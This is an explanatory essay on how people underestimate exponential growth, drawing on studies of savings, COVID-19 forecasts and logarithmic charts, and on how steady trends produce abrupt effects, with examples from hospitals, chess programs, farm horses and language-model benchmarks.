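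In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman looked for the effect in the 1977 and 1983 rounds of the Survey of Consumer Finances, a US household survey that contained one suitable question about interest rates. According to Levy and Tasoff's summary, households with larger errors on that question had more short-term debt relative to income, but not more long-term debt. They also saved less, held a smaller share of their portfolios in stocks and had lower net worth. Stango and Zinman's theory predicts this whole pattern. A general tendency of careless people to borrow too much would less easily explain why long-term debt was no higher.

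A single survey question is a rough measure, though. Levy and Tasoff point out that respondents earned nothing for a correct answer, that the answer depended on their beliefs about typical interest rates, and that calculating it took several steps. Some of the correlation may therefore come from general skill with numbers, which could affect household finances in many other ways.

Levy and Tasoff's own measure avoids most of these problems, and they still find a large association. An accuracy of 1 is associated with 55% to 90% more accumulated assets than an accuracy of 0, after they adjust for income, education, age and other characteristics. The adjustment can't rule out that having savings improves accuracy, since people with savings have more reason to learn how they grow. Levy and Tasoff also estimate that the bias costs the median American the equivalent of 2% to 5% of lifetime wealth.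 They call this a "back of the envelope" calculation, and it assumes that the bias causes the behavior their model predicts.

Changes in the law offer a somewhat better test. In a 2011 paper, which Levy and Tasoff also summarize, Stango and Zinman compared loans made with and without enforcement of rules requiring lenders to disclose the annual percentage rate. The gap between the rates paid by the most and least biased borrowers was smaller under enforcement. This suggests that lenders charged biased borrowers more when disclosure wasn't enforced.

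In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), researchers told a randomly chosen group that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that US cases were doubling every three days. The message changed the group's estimates of recent case numbers, and correcting the misperception raised support for social distancing. Random assignment means the message caused the change. But the message also contained alarming news about the epidemic, which might have raised support even among people who had no bias to correct. The researchers measured what people supported, which may differ from what they did.

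### How strong the bias is, and where it weakens

Converting each answer into doublings makes the experiments easier to compare. The first row uses the fitted model for Wagenaar and Timmers's students, the next two use median estimates, and the last applies Levy and Tasoff's median accuracy to a 40-year investment.

| Growth to estimate | Correct number of doublings | Doublings in the typical answer | Correct value divided by typical answer |
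|---|---|---|---|
| 172% per step for 4 steps (Wagenaar and Timmers) | 5.8 | 1.6 | 19 |
| 26% a day for 30 days (Schonger and Sele) | 10.0 | 3.9 | 67 |
| 9% a day for 30 days (Schonger and Sele) | 3.7 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 7% a year for 40 years (Levy and Tasoff) | 3.9 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

When the true growth was about four doublings and the question stated the rate, people's estimates amounted to roughly two-thirds of those doublings, so they were too low by a factor of about two and a half. At ten doublings, the estimates amounted to fewer than half and were too low by a factor of 67. The Leiden students did worst relative to the number of doublings, probably in part because they had to work out the growth rate in 20 seconds. The size of the bias therefore varies, and a β of 0.2, which describes hurried guesses about a very steep series, would greatly exaggerate an ordinary saver's error.

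The direction of the error is more consistent. Underestimation appears among students and in the general US population, and with pollution, disease and money. It also seems specific to compound growth. In a 521-person experiment reported in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), participants extended linear trends accurately but underestimated exponential ones in noisy data.

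Findings on exponential decline conflict. Levy and Tasoff's participants tended to undervalue an asset that loses a fixed percentage every year, as people do if they subtract the same amount each time. Timmers and Wagenaar's students, who saw falling series of numbers, were much more accurate than others had been with rising series. When they erred on the steeper series, they usually made the numbers fall too slowly. A general tendency to ignore compounding would explain Levy and Tasoff's result but not Timmers and Wagenaar's.

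The experiments support the claim that exponential growth tends to surprise observers, even under conditions that favor accurate prediction. Participants had the growth rate or a clean series of past values, and the researchers had asked them to think about the future. The owner of the lily pond, who looks only at how much water is still open, has less information.

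## Why people misjudge doubling, and what reduces the error

Many participants in these experiments knew the growth rate and still guessed too low. There are four main explanations, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| People extend growth in a straight line | Estimates are close to linear growth, however the question presents it |
| People mistake a noisy exponential for a quadratic | Estimates are too low for scattered data but not for a clean curve |
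| People can't do the arithmetic | A calculator or an easier sum removes the error |
| People expect growth to slow | Easier arithmetic makes little difference, and the error disappears when growth can't slow |

Expecting a slowdown is often sensible, since most real growth slows. More than one explanation for misjudging doubling could be true of the same person, but experiments can separate them by changing one thing at a time, such as the noise in a graph or the wording of a question.

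### Clean curves and noisy ones

Ciccione and colleagues showed 521 participants plotted points and asked where the trend would go next. They varied whether the points followed a straight line or an exponential curve, whether participants pointed to the answer or gave a number, whether the vertical axis was linear or logarithmic, and how much random noise the points had.

Participants underestimated noisy exponentials whether they pointed or gave a number. But they correctly perceived the growth of clean exponentials either way, according to *La perception des graphiques* (Dehaene, 2025), a lecture on this research. People who always continued a curve in a straight line would have underestimated the clean exponentials too.

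An earlier experiment also counts against the straight-line explanation. In *Can humans perform mental regression on a graph?*, Ciccione and Dehaene (2021) asked people to extend straight lines, bent lines, quadratics and waves. Dehaene explains that all the curves had the same slope at their right-hand end, so anyone who just continued that slope would have given the same answer every time. Participants instead adapted their answers to the type of curve.

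Ciccione and colleagues could explain the errors with a model in which people sometimes mistake a noisy exponential for a quadratic. The two curves can look alike over the range of the data and then diverge quickly. The table sets the last visible point to 1 and continues the curve as an exponential, a quadratic and a straight line. The quadratic matches the exponential's height, slope and curvature at that point, and the straight line matches its height and slope.

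| Doublings after the last point | Exponential | Quadratic | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 32 | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 7.9 |

Someone who sees a quadratic is only 3% too low after one doubling, but too low by a factor of 32 after ten.

This explanation applies only when people have to infer the curve from data. It can't explain why they underestimate compound interest at a stated rate. It also fits the 1975 pollution experiment poorly, because the five numbers in that experiment were exact apart from rounding. Many curves could still fit so few numbers, though.

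Dehaene recommends drawing the best-fitting exponential over scattered data. Results for clean curves support this, but the drawn curve would mislead readers if growth had begun to level off.

### A percentage or a doubling time

In Schonger and Sele's epidemic experiment, *Intuition and exponential growth*, the low estimates came from 116 students who read that 974 cases would grow by 26% a day, or by 9% a day in a slower outbreak. Another 111 students read that the cases would double every three days, or every eight days in the slower outbreak.

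| Question | Correct answer | Median, given a percentage | Median, given a doubling time | Too low, given a percentage | Too low, given a doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, slower outbreak | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 65% | 41% |
| Cases after 30 days, faster outbreak | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 | 90% | 67% |
| Cases prevented by slowing the outbreak | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 | 94% | 87% |

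For the faster outbreak, giving participants a doubling time instead of a percentage raised the median answer 17-fold. The typical participant allowed for about eight of the ten doublings, up from fewer than four. Since 256,000 is exactly 1,000 doubled eight times, some participants may have rounded 974 up to 1,000, started doubling and lost count.

Expecting the epidemic to slow can't explain this difference, because both groups were estimating the same epidemic. Straight-line thinking doesn't explain the second group's estimates either, because adding 974 cases every three days would give only about 10,700.

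The arithmetic explanation fits better. Hardly anyone can multiply by 1.26 thirty times in their head, but doubling a number ten times is tedious rather than difficult. The wording may also have helped, since a reader could take "26% a day" to mean 26% of the original 974 cases, while "doubles every three days" is harder to misread that way. The experiment can't separate the effect of easier arithmetic from that of a clearer description.

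Knowing about the bias was not enough to prevent it. In both groups, more than 80% of participants believed that most of the others would guess too low. The participants were students at Swiss universities who studied subjects outside science and engineering, and they answered in late March 2020, when exponential growth was in the news.

The question about prevented cases remained hard even with doubling times. Participants could have answered it by taking the difference between their other two estimates, but only 23% of the percentage group and 15% of the doubling-time group gave exactly that number. Most of the rest gave a smaller one.

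People judged the same benefit much more accurately when it was described as time gained. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, report that the median participant then judged it correctly. Time is easier to work with because it rises in proportion to the number of doublings. Ten doublings take 30 days at the faster pace and 80 days at the slower one, so slowing the outbreak gains 50 days.

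### What a calculator fixes

If arithmetic is the main problem, a calculator should remove most of the error. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) tested this with 76 business students at a German university. The students answered 14 questions about savings and investments, first unaided and then with a pocket calculator, and earned more for accurate answers.

Participants got within 10% of the correct value on only 8% of their answers without help. They did so on 75% with the calculator, though that share varied greatly by type of question.

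| Type of question | Within 10%, unaided | Within 10%, with calculator | Students' average confidence, with calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One growing amount | 11% | 89% | 89% |
| Two growing amounts, added or subtracted | 5% | 87% | 83% |
| Two growth processes, multiplied | 8% | 78% | 80% |
| Several deposits growing for different times | 2% | 10% | 59% |

On the first three types of problem, most of the students knew what to calculate but couldn't do it in their heads. On the last type, which included savings plans with yearly contributions, most didn't know the method, so the calculator helped little.

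The median unaided estimate of a future value was 54% too low, and the median estimate of a present value was 41% too high. Both errors come from allowing for too little compounding. Difficulty with arithmetic doesn't explain why the errors lean this way, because people who can't calculate an answer might guess too high as often as too low. When the students couldn't do the sum, they seem to have fallen back on a guess closer to linear growth. They also had little reason to expect growth to slow, because the investment was hypothetical.

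These students had studied compound interest the year before, and the general public does worse. About a third of Levy and Tasoff's American participants ignored compounding even though they could use calculators, which help only people who know what to calculate.

Cordes and colleagues also tested whether the students knew how wrong they were. Unaided, the students were overconfident, though they didn't think they were usually right. On average, they gave themselves a 37% chance of being within 10% of the correct value, more than four times their actual success rate.

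The students could also bid up to €15 on each question to have their calculator answer count instead of their unaided one. On the simplest questions they bid an average of €8.27, and the calculator raised their earnings by €8.23. They knew they needed help, but they overestimated how much the calculator would provide on the hardest questions, where they bid an average of €8.65 and it raised their earnings by only €1.62.

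### Do people expect the growth to slow?

When people underestimate future growth, they may be expecting it to slow down. Asking about past growth rules out this explanation. In the first of the three American studies in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Joris Lammers and colleagues asked participants to estimate US coronavirus cases over the previous five days. On average, the estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and participants underestimated the growth over the whole period by 46%. Some may have misjudged it because they hadn't followed the news.

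Another way is to make the correct answer include the slowdown. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues showed 122 people the first 20 days of simulated outbreaks and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. Daily growth fell from 100% at the start to between 22% and 29% at the end. Participants who saw the outbreaks on a linear axis still guessed too low.

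In Lammers and colleagues' third study, participants knew the current number of US cases and that it was doubling every three days. They estimated the number 15 days later, after five doublings. Some first wrote down estimates for days 3, 6, 9 and 12, and their final estimates were on average 2.73 times as high as those of people who answered in one step. If people had guessed low because they expected the epidemic to slow, writing down the steps should have made much less difference.

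Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, got a similar result with 124 students in Germany. The group given space for the intermediate steps and advice to double the number every three days made estimates 142% higher than the other group's. Because the same group received both kinds of help, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

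Jäckle and Ettensperger also reanalyzed the American data. They suspect that 10% to 15% of Lammers's participants answered carelessly, because many gave unrealistically high numbers even at the first step. Such answers would raise the average, so the 173% figure may be too large. But careless answers are unlikely to explain the whole effect, given the German result.

An expected slowdown may still explain some low answers in other experiments, most likely those about the 1975 pollution index.

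### Does a better estimate change people's views?

Lammers and colleagues' message about doubling raised support for social distancing, but it also contained alarming news, which could itself have raised support. Their third study largely avoids this problem because both groups had the same facts. Participants who worked in steps still supported distancing and a lockdown more than the other group did, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

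The German experiment only partly confirms this. Students who received help approved more strongly of limits on social contact. For closing restaurants, requiring masks and teaching partly online, any differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Testing four measures separately at the usual 5% level can raise the chance of at least one false positive to as much as 19%. The evidence that better estimates raise support is therefore fairly good for reducing contact but weak for the other measures.

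The bias may also affect what people expect of the economy. In *Exponential Growth Bias in the Prediction of COVID-19 Spread and Economic Expectation* (2020), people who underestimated the spread more were more optimistic about the economy and their own finances. This is a correlation, and general optimism might explain both.

### Reading logarithmic charts

Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, which should make it easier to extend, and Ciccione and colleagues found that using this axis did reduce the underestimation. But other experiments show that many people can't read a logarithmic axis.

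Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*, showed about 2,000 US residents a chart of the country's COVID-19 deaths and asked in which of two weeks deaths had increased more. With a linear axis, 84% answered correctly, compared with 41% with a logarithmic one. The gap was larger for a similar question about a fictional infection. The regression results in their journal article, *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, imply that about 92% answered that question correctly with the linear axis and 10% with the logarithmic one.

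The logarithmic group also made worse forecasts. It predicted an average of 71,250 deaths a week later, the linear group predicted 63,429, and the actual number was 54,256. Deaths were growing by less than 5% a day by then, so this is a poor test of whether a logarithmic axis helps people anticipate rapid growth.

The chart may have made the logarithmic axis harder to read. Mother Jones' *Chart Trivia* (2020) objected that the axis started at 0.1, which is an odd place to begin counting deaths. A reader of the blog post pointed out that the axis had no labels between 10,000 and 100,000. In reply, Romano and colleagues accepted that a different chart or different questions might favor the logarithmic scale.

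In *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues showed that the type of question matters. They gave 95 Lithuanian students a chart of fictional COVID-19 cases in three countries, with either a linear or a logarithmic axis.

| Task | Correct, linear axis | Correct, logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Read the number of cases on one day | 86% | 42% |
| Say when daily cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
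| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Predict which other country's path an outbreak would follow | 60% | 96% |

A common mistake was to read a point halfway between 100 and 1,000 on the logarithmic axis as 500. The correct value is about 316, because each half of the distance multiplies the value by about 3.16. On the prediction task, students could compare the slopes of the lines without reading numbers. When they had to predict a number of cases, they guessed too low with the linear axis and too high with the logarithmic one.

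Hutzler and colleagues explained logarithmic scales to their participants before asking for forecasts. With a logarithmic axis, participants' numerical forecasts were nearly correct when growth averaged 31% a day. The logarithmic axis was still better than the linear one at 34%, but at 36% to 38% it had no consistent advantage over a linear axis that fitted the data. Extending the linear axis to 10,000 cases, ten times the height of the fitted version, made early growth look flat, and participants underestimated growth more. Extending the logarithmic axis did not have this effect.

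The two sets of results are therefore compatible. It is easier to see whether growth is continuing at the same rate on a logarithmic axis, and how much the quantity has grown on a linear one. A chart for the general public could show both.

A short explanation also helps. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues gave their students a two-slide lesson, added labels and gridlines to the charts, and repeated the questions. With the logarithmic axis, correct readings of the number of cases rose from 35% to 89% among computer science students, but only from 50% to 58% among language students. With the linear axis, correct predictions of an outbreak's path rose from 61% to 93% across both groups. Every student took the lesson, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice.

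The evidence that the axis changes people's policy views is weaker. In their journal article, Romano and colleagues report differences in worry about the epidemic and in views on closing businesses, wearing masks and paying a tax for them. None of these differences is statistically significant at the 5% level when the two groups are compared directly. They become significant only after adjustment for other answers, including how well people had understood the charts. The axis had affected that understanding, so the adjusted comparison is hard to interpret. They also mention a Canadian study that found no effect on support for confinement.

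### Too little compounding

A combination of explanations best fits the evidence. Most people recognize that growth builds on itself, but when the calculation is too hard, they guess and allow for too little compounding. When the growth rate is stated, arithmetic is the main obstacle for people who understand compounding, which would explain why doubling times, intermediate steps and calculators all help. On noisy graphs, people probably also confuse exponential curves with quadratic ones. A substantial minority project growth as a straight line, including the third of Levy and Tasoff's sample who ignored compounding altogether. The expectation that growth will slow explains the least in these experiments.

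Stating a doubling time is the remedy with the clearest support, because Schonger and Sele changed only the description of the growth. The median answer for the fast outbreak was roughly six doublings too low, and stating the doubling time made up about four of them. Working in steps added between one and one and a half doublings to the average answer in the American and German experiments, where everyone already had enough information to work out the doubling time. Even with a doubling time, two-thirds of Schonger and Sele's participants guessed too low for the fast outbreak, so getting an accurate figure still requires calculating it.

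## How smooth growth produces an abrupt effect

Someone who correctly calculates how large a quantity will become can still misjudge its effects, because effects are rarely proportional to their causes. A river causes no flooding as it rises within its banks, but once it reaches the top, another half meter of water can fill every cellar in town.

A response curve shows how the size of an effect depends on the level of a quantity, and it is steep around a threshold. The rim of the yeast vat is a perfectly sharp threshold, but most thresholds are spread over a range of levels. The effect then arrives more abruptly when that range is narrower or the quantity grows through it faster.

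### Steepness and doubling time

Pharmacologists use a simple formula to relate the dose of a drug to its effect, and it suits many other blurred thresholds:

effect = x^h / (x^h + K^h)

Here x is the level of the quantity, K is the level that produces half the maximum effect, and h sets the steepness. The effect reaches 10% of its maximum when (x/K)^h is 1/9, and 90% when (x/K)^h is 9. Between those points (x/K)^h grows 81-fold, so x grows by a factor of 81^(1/h). If x doubles every T, the effect rises from 10% to 90% in

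T × log2(81) / h, or about 6.3 × T / h

With an h of 1, the rise takes 6.3 doublings. With an h of 4, x only has to triple, which takes 1.6 doublings.

| Level of the quantity | Effect if h = 1 | Effect if h = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| K/16 | 5.9% | 0.002% |
| K/4 | 20% | 0.4% |
| K/2 | 33% | 5.9% |
| K | 50% | 50% |
| 2K | 67% | 94% |
| 4K | 80% | 99.6% |
| 16K | 94% | 99.998% |

Someone who watches only the effect gets much less warning when the response is steep. The effect reaches 6% four doublings before the quantity reaches K if h is 1, but only one doubling before if h is 4. Even the steep effect grows exponentially from the start. Far below K it is roughly (x/K)^h, so when h is 4 it doubles four times as often as the quantity, but from a far smaller base.

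The time an effect takes to go from 10% to 90% depends only on the doubling time T divided by the steepness h, so a steep response to slow growth can take as long as a gentle response to fast growth. An h of 4 with a doubling time of eight years gives 12.7 years, and so does an h of 1 with a doubling time of two years. Steepness alone doesn't make an effect sudden. At the 36-year doubling time that Bartlett gave for world population, an effect with an h of 4 would take 57 years.

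Under this formula, the effect of an exponentially growing quantity follows an S-shaped logistic curve over time. The effect grows almost exponentially at first, then levels off at a ceiling even while the quantity keeps doubling. The formula also assumes that some level K exists, which is open to question for many proposed thresholds, including the estimated computing power of the human brain.

### Full hospitals and chain reactions

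The simplest cause of a steep response is a capacity running out. Suppose a hospital has 100 beds, 25 patients need one today, and the number doubles every three days. Everyone gets a bed until day 6, when the hospital is exactly full. The number of patients keeps doubling at the same rate, so by day 9 there are 200 and half of them have no bed, and by day 12 three-quarters have none. The share without a bed is 1 − 2^(−d), where d is the number of doublings since the hospital filled up. It climbs from 10% to 90% in 3.2 doublings, or nine and a half days.

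A nuclear chain reaction is different, because crossing its threshold changes how it grows. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Let k be the average number of further fissions that each fission triggers. If k is below 1, the chain dies out, and one fission leads to an average total of 1 / (1 − k) fissions, including the first. That total is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when k is 0.99 and 1,000 when k is 0.999. If k is above 1, the average number of fissions grows exponentially as long as k stays above 1.

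A small difference in k around 1 therefore has a large effect over many generations. Over 1,000 generations, a k of 0.99 reduces the average number of fissions per generation to about 0.00004 of its starting value, while a k of 1.01 multiplies it by about 21,000. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago crossed this threshold by pulling a control rod out of a uranium pile in steps. The neutron count rose and then leveled off after each of the earlier steps, but it kept climbing after the last one.

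An epidemic has the same threshold, at the point where each patient infects more than one other person on average. Below it, cases arriving from elsewhere cause only short chains of infection, while above it the outbreak keeps doubling without them. By contrast, in the crowded hospital and in the examples of chess players, farm horses and multi-step tasks discussed below, the underlying trend can continue exactly as before while its effect changes abruptly.

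### Chess programs and a fixed rival

Steady progress can also have an abrupt effect when it overtakes a rival that isn't improving. Andy Jones, one of the first researchers hired at the AI company Anthropic, describes several cases in *Horses* (2025), the text of a five-minute talk. He writes that "Progress in chess was steady. Equivalence to humans was sudden." According to Jones, computer chess improved by 50 Elo points a year for 40 years from 1985. In 2000 a human grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later the same grandmaster would lose 90%.

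Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. If a player leads by d points, the formula gives

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equally rated players each have an expected score of 50%. A rating lead of 100 points raises this to 64%, 200 points to 76% and 400 points to 91%. The odds, meaning one player's expected score divided by the other's, double about every 120 points and increase tenfold every 400. The rating is therefore a logarithmic measure, like the decibel.

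Whether a straight-line rise in Elo counts as exponential progress depends on which measure one prefers. CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) describes a disagreement about this. An earlier post in the series had used the steady rise of chess ratings to argue that exponential improvements in computer speed and algorithms sometimes bring less-than-exponential improvements in performance. Some readers replied that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. Both descriptions predict the same game results. If a program gains 50 points a year, its rating rises in a straight line while its odds against a fixed opponent double every 2.4 years.

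Jones's figures are not quite consistent under this formula. An expected score of 90% requires a lead of 382 points, and one of 10% means trailing by 382. Getting from one to the other takes 763 points, or about 15 years at 50 points a year. In ten years at that rate, the grandmaster's expected score would fall only from 90% to 34%. A full reversal in ten years would need 76 points a year. Fifteen years is a minimum, because Jones writes about winning and losing 90% of games outright, which requires larger rating gaps if some of the other games are draws.

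The starting date is doubtful too. If a grandmaster still had a 90% expected score in 2000, the two sides would have become equal in about 2007 or 2008. But AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* recounts that IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, by 3½ to 2½ under standard tournament time controls. Six games are weak evidence about an expected score, and Deep Blue was a specialized supercomputer. Jones may have meant programs on ordinary computers, in which case the date of the crossing depends on the machine as well as the rival.

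The evidence for steady progress is much better. AI Impacts looked at the best program on a Swedish rating list at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 and found a regular upward trend. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled about four years of ordinary progress, and new hardware in the tests probably caused part of it.

Jones is right that smooth progress took computers from nearly always losing to nearly always winning. But that shift took 15 years, more than a third of the 40-year trend, so "sudden" is a strong word for it. It also happened only because human grandmasters improved more slowly than computers. If both had gained 50 points a year, the expected score would never have changed.

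### Horses and tractors

A substitute can have little effect while it costs more than what it might replace, and a large effect once it costs less. Jones's title example illustrates this. Jones writes that engines, invented in 1700, improved by 20% a decade for 200 years, with no noticeable effect on horses for the first 120, and that 90% of US horses then disappeared between 1930 and 1950. The dates are loose, since the first 120 years end in 1820, 110 years before that decline begins.

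Something that improves 20% a decade takes 38 years to double. At that rate, an effect can rise from 10% to 90% in 20 years only if h is about 12. Engines would then have gone from replacing a tenth of the horses to replacing nine-tenths while getting just 44% better. That might happen if every owner faced the same costs, but farms differed greatly.

The actual decline was slower. USDA's *Horses and Mules* gives census counts of the animals on US farms since 1840. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) estimates how much of the farms' pulling power came from tractors.

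| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Tractors' share of pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 4.3 million | – |
| 1880 | 12.2 million | – |
| 1900 | 21.5 million | – |
| 1920 | 25.2 million | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 88% |
| 1959 | 2.9 million | 97% (1960) |

Between 1930 and 1950 the number of horses and mules on farms fell by 60%, well short of 90%. It took from 1920 to 1959 to fall by 88%. Farms lost between 4.7 and 6.3 million animals in each interval after 1920, so on an ordinary chart the decline looks more gradual than abrupt. The percentage losses did grow, however. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) puts them at 44% in the two decades to 1940, 46% in the 1940s and more than 57% from 1950 to 1958. These counts combine horses with mules, and Jones may have used another series.

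The decline in horses off the farm fits the claim better. Olmstead and Rhode cite estimates that their number fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925. The total loss was 89% in 15 years, more than half of it in the last five.

A bigger problem for Jones's account is that more fuel-efficient steam engines would not have replaced the farm horse. White explains in *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* that steam tractors weighed more than 30,000 pounds, tended to sink in mud and could explode. In the 1890s manufacturers built fewer than 2,000 a year, and animal power on farms was growing much faster than steam power.

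The gasoline engine made a lighter machine possible, but the first gasoline tractors, on sale from 1902, still weighed 20,000 pounds or more. Ford's small, cheap Fordson of 1917 plowed well, but its steel wheels and low clearance made it unsuitable for weeding between rows of growing corn or cotton, so many farmers still needed horses. The Farmall, which International Harvester introduced in the mid-1920s, sat high enough to weed row crops too. Olmstead and Rhode report that general-purpose tractors like it made up 38% of sales in 1935 and 85% in 1940. Rubber tires, available from 1932, improved pulling efficiency by as much as half in some uses.

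New designs thus accounted for much of what Jones attributes to gradual improvement. Some broader measure, such as the cost of pulling a plow across an acre, may have improved smoothly through all these changes, but Jones doesn't offer one, and Olmstead and Rhode describe several key advances within an otherwise gradual process.

The change took decades partly because there was no single break-even point. Larger farms generally bought tractors first. Many farmers used a tractor for some jobs and horses for others, and in 1940 about four-fifths of the farms with a tractor still had horses or mules. Olmstead and Rhode also argue that the spread of tractors affected the prices of horses and feed. Cheaper horses and feed would have kept animals competitive for longer. Each farm might switch abruptly, but millions of switches at different dates add up to a gentle curve. The ratio of tractor power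 to animal power doubled about every five years between 1920 and 1960, and at that pace it takes about 32 years for the tractors' share to rise from 10% to 90%.

Counts of draft animals may also understate how quickly farmers decided to switch to tractors. A horse works for many years, so a farmer who would never buy another might keep the ones already on the farm. When Olmstead and Rhode analyzed the change as the replacement of long-lived capital, they found a much faster shift to tractors than earlier research had.

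Jones's most personal example has few of these brakes. In 2024 he and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 questions a month from new colleagues. That December, Anthropic's AI model Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, 80% of the questions Jones used to get had stopped coming, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month at what he estimates was a thousandth of his cost. The steep response is unsurprising, because all the askers worked for one company and only had to type their questions somewhere else. Most of the 30,000 were additional questions, since the staff had been answering only 4,000. This is one employee's account of a single task, which Jones notes was only part of the job.

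### Many steps in a row

Some tasks succeed only if every step does. If each of n steps works with probability p, and the failures are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n. For a task of 100 steps, the success rate is 0.003% when p is 90%, 37% when p is 99%, and 90% when p is 99.9%. Nearly all the improvement in the success rate comes in the last percentage point or two of p.

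How abrupt this is depends on what one measures. As the success rate for 100 steps rises from 10% to 90%, the reliability of each step rises only from 97.7% to 99.9%, so a small gain in reliability seems to have a sudden, large effect. But the error rate per step falls from 2.3% to 0.1%, which is about 4.4 halvings. If the error rate halves once a year, the change takes more than four years.

Longer tasks delay the change without making it much faster. For 1,000 steps, the error rate must fall to a tenth of what 100 steps require, which takes another 3.3 halvings. The rise from 10% to 90% then takes 4.4 halvings, just as before. (On the same assumptions, an AI model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, doubles whenever its error rate halves.)

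Success rates on real tasks often differ from p^n. A worker who notices a mistake can go back and fix it, which makes long tasks more feasible than the formula predicts. Failures can also cluster, so some tasks are easy throughout and others contain one step that a person or machine can never do.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about this arithmetic in 2022 and 2023 while trying to understand why language models sometimes seemed to acquire abilities all at once. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not predict it. On several tests, including arithmetic with numbers of a few digits, scores stayed near zero or the level of random guessing as models grew, then rose sharply.

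Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring often created the jump. Many tests used exact matching, which gives credit only if every character or word-piece is right. If a model has probability p of getting each piece right, its probability of getting an n-piece answer right is roughly p^n.

| Chance of getting one piece right | Exact match, 5 pieces | Exact match, 20 pieces |
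|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

A model that improves from 50% to 80% accuracy per piece still scores near zero on the 20-piece answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family of models by the number of changes needed to correct them, the improvement looked smooth. They found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in a large collection of tests occurred under two scoring rules. One was exact matching, and the other gave full credit for ranking the right choice first and none otherwise. They also produced similar jumps in image-processing networks by choosing an all-or-nothing measure.

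Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation themselves, noting that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, could improve steadily while its test score stayed flat. The dispute was therefore more about how many of the jumps the scoring could explain than about whether there was smooth progress underneath.

Later work suggests that all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain every sudden jump in ability. Du, Zeng, Dong and Tang (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by loss instead of size. On some tests, models scored no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even with partial credit. But loss falls slowly as developers add computing power, so an improvement that looks abrupt when plotted against loss may be spread over a large increase in computing power, and therefore over a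 long time.

The formula p^n, which assumes independent steps, doesn't describe multiple-choice tests well. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) points out that scores on these tests depend on the probability a model gives to the wrong choices as well as the right one. A model can give more probability to the right choice and still get no credit, because the probability it gives to a particular wrong choice has grown even more.

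### From 5% to 97.6% on fixed problems

A more recent case, with far more capable models, is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of exceptionally hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI uses to test AI. An answer earns one point if it is correct and nothing otherwise. At the launch in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

The scores in between come from two versions of the test. On the original version, Grok 4 scored 2% in July 2025 and the later Gemini 3 Pro scored 19%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lists GPT-5 Pro at 13%, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI published the scores on the corrected version in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the model.

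| Model | Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | original | 2% |
| GPT-5 Pro | original | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | original | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | original | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | corrected | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5 | corrected | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | corrected | 97.6% |

GPT-6 Astra's score corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. By then, AI models had solved every problem at least once and Epoch AI had declared the test saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

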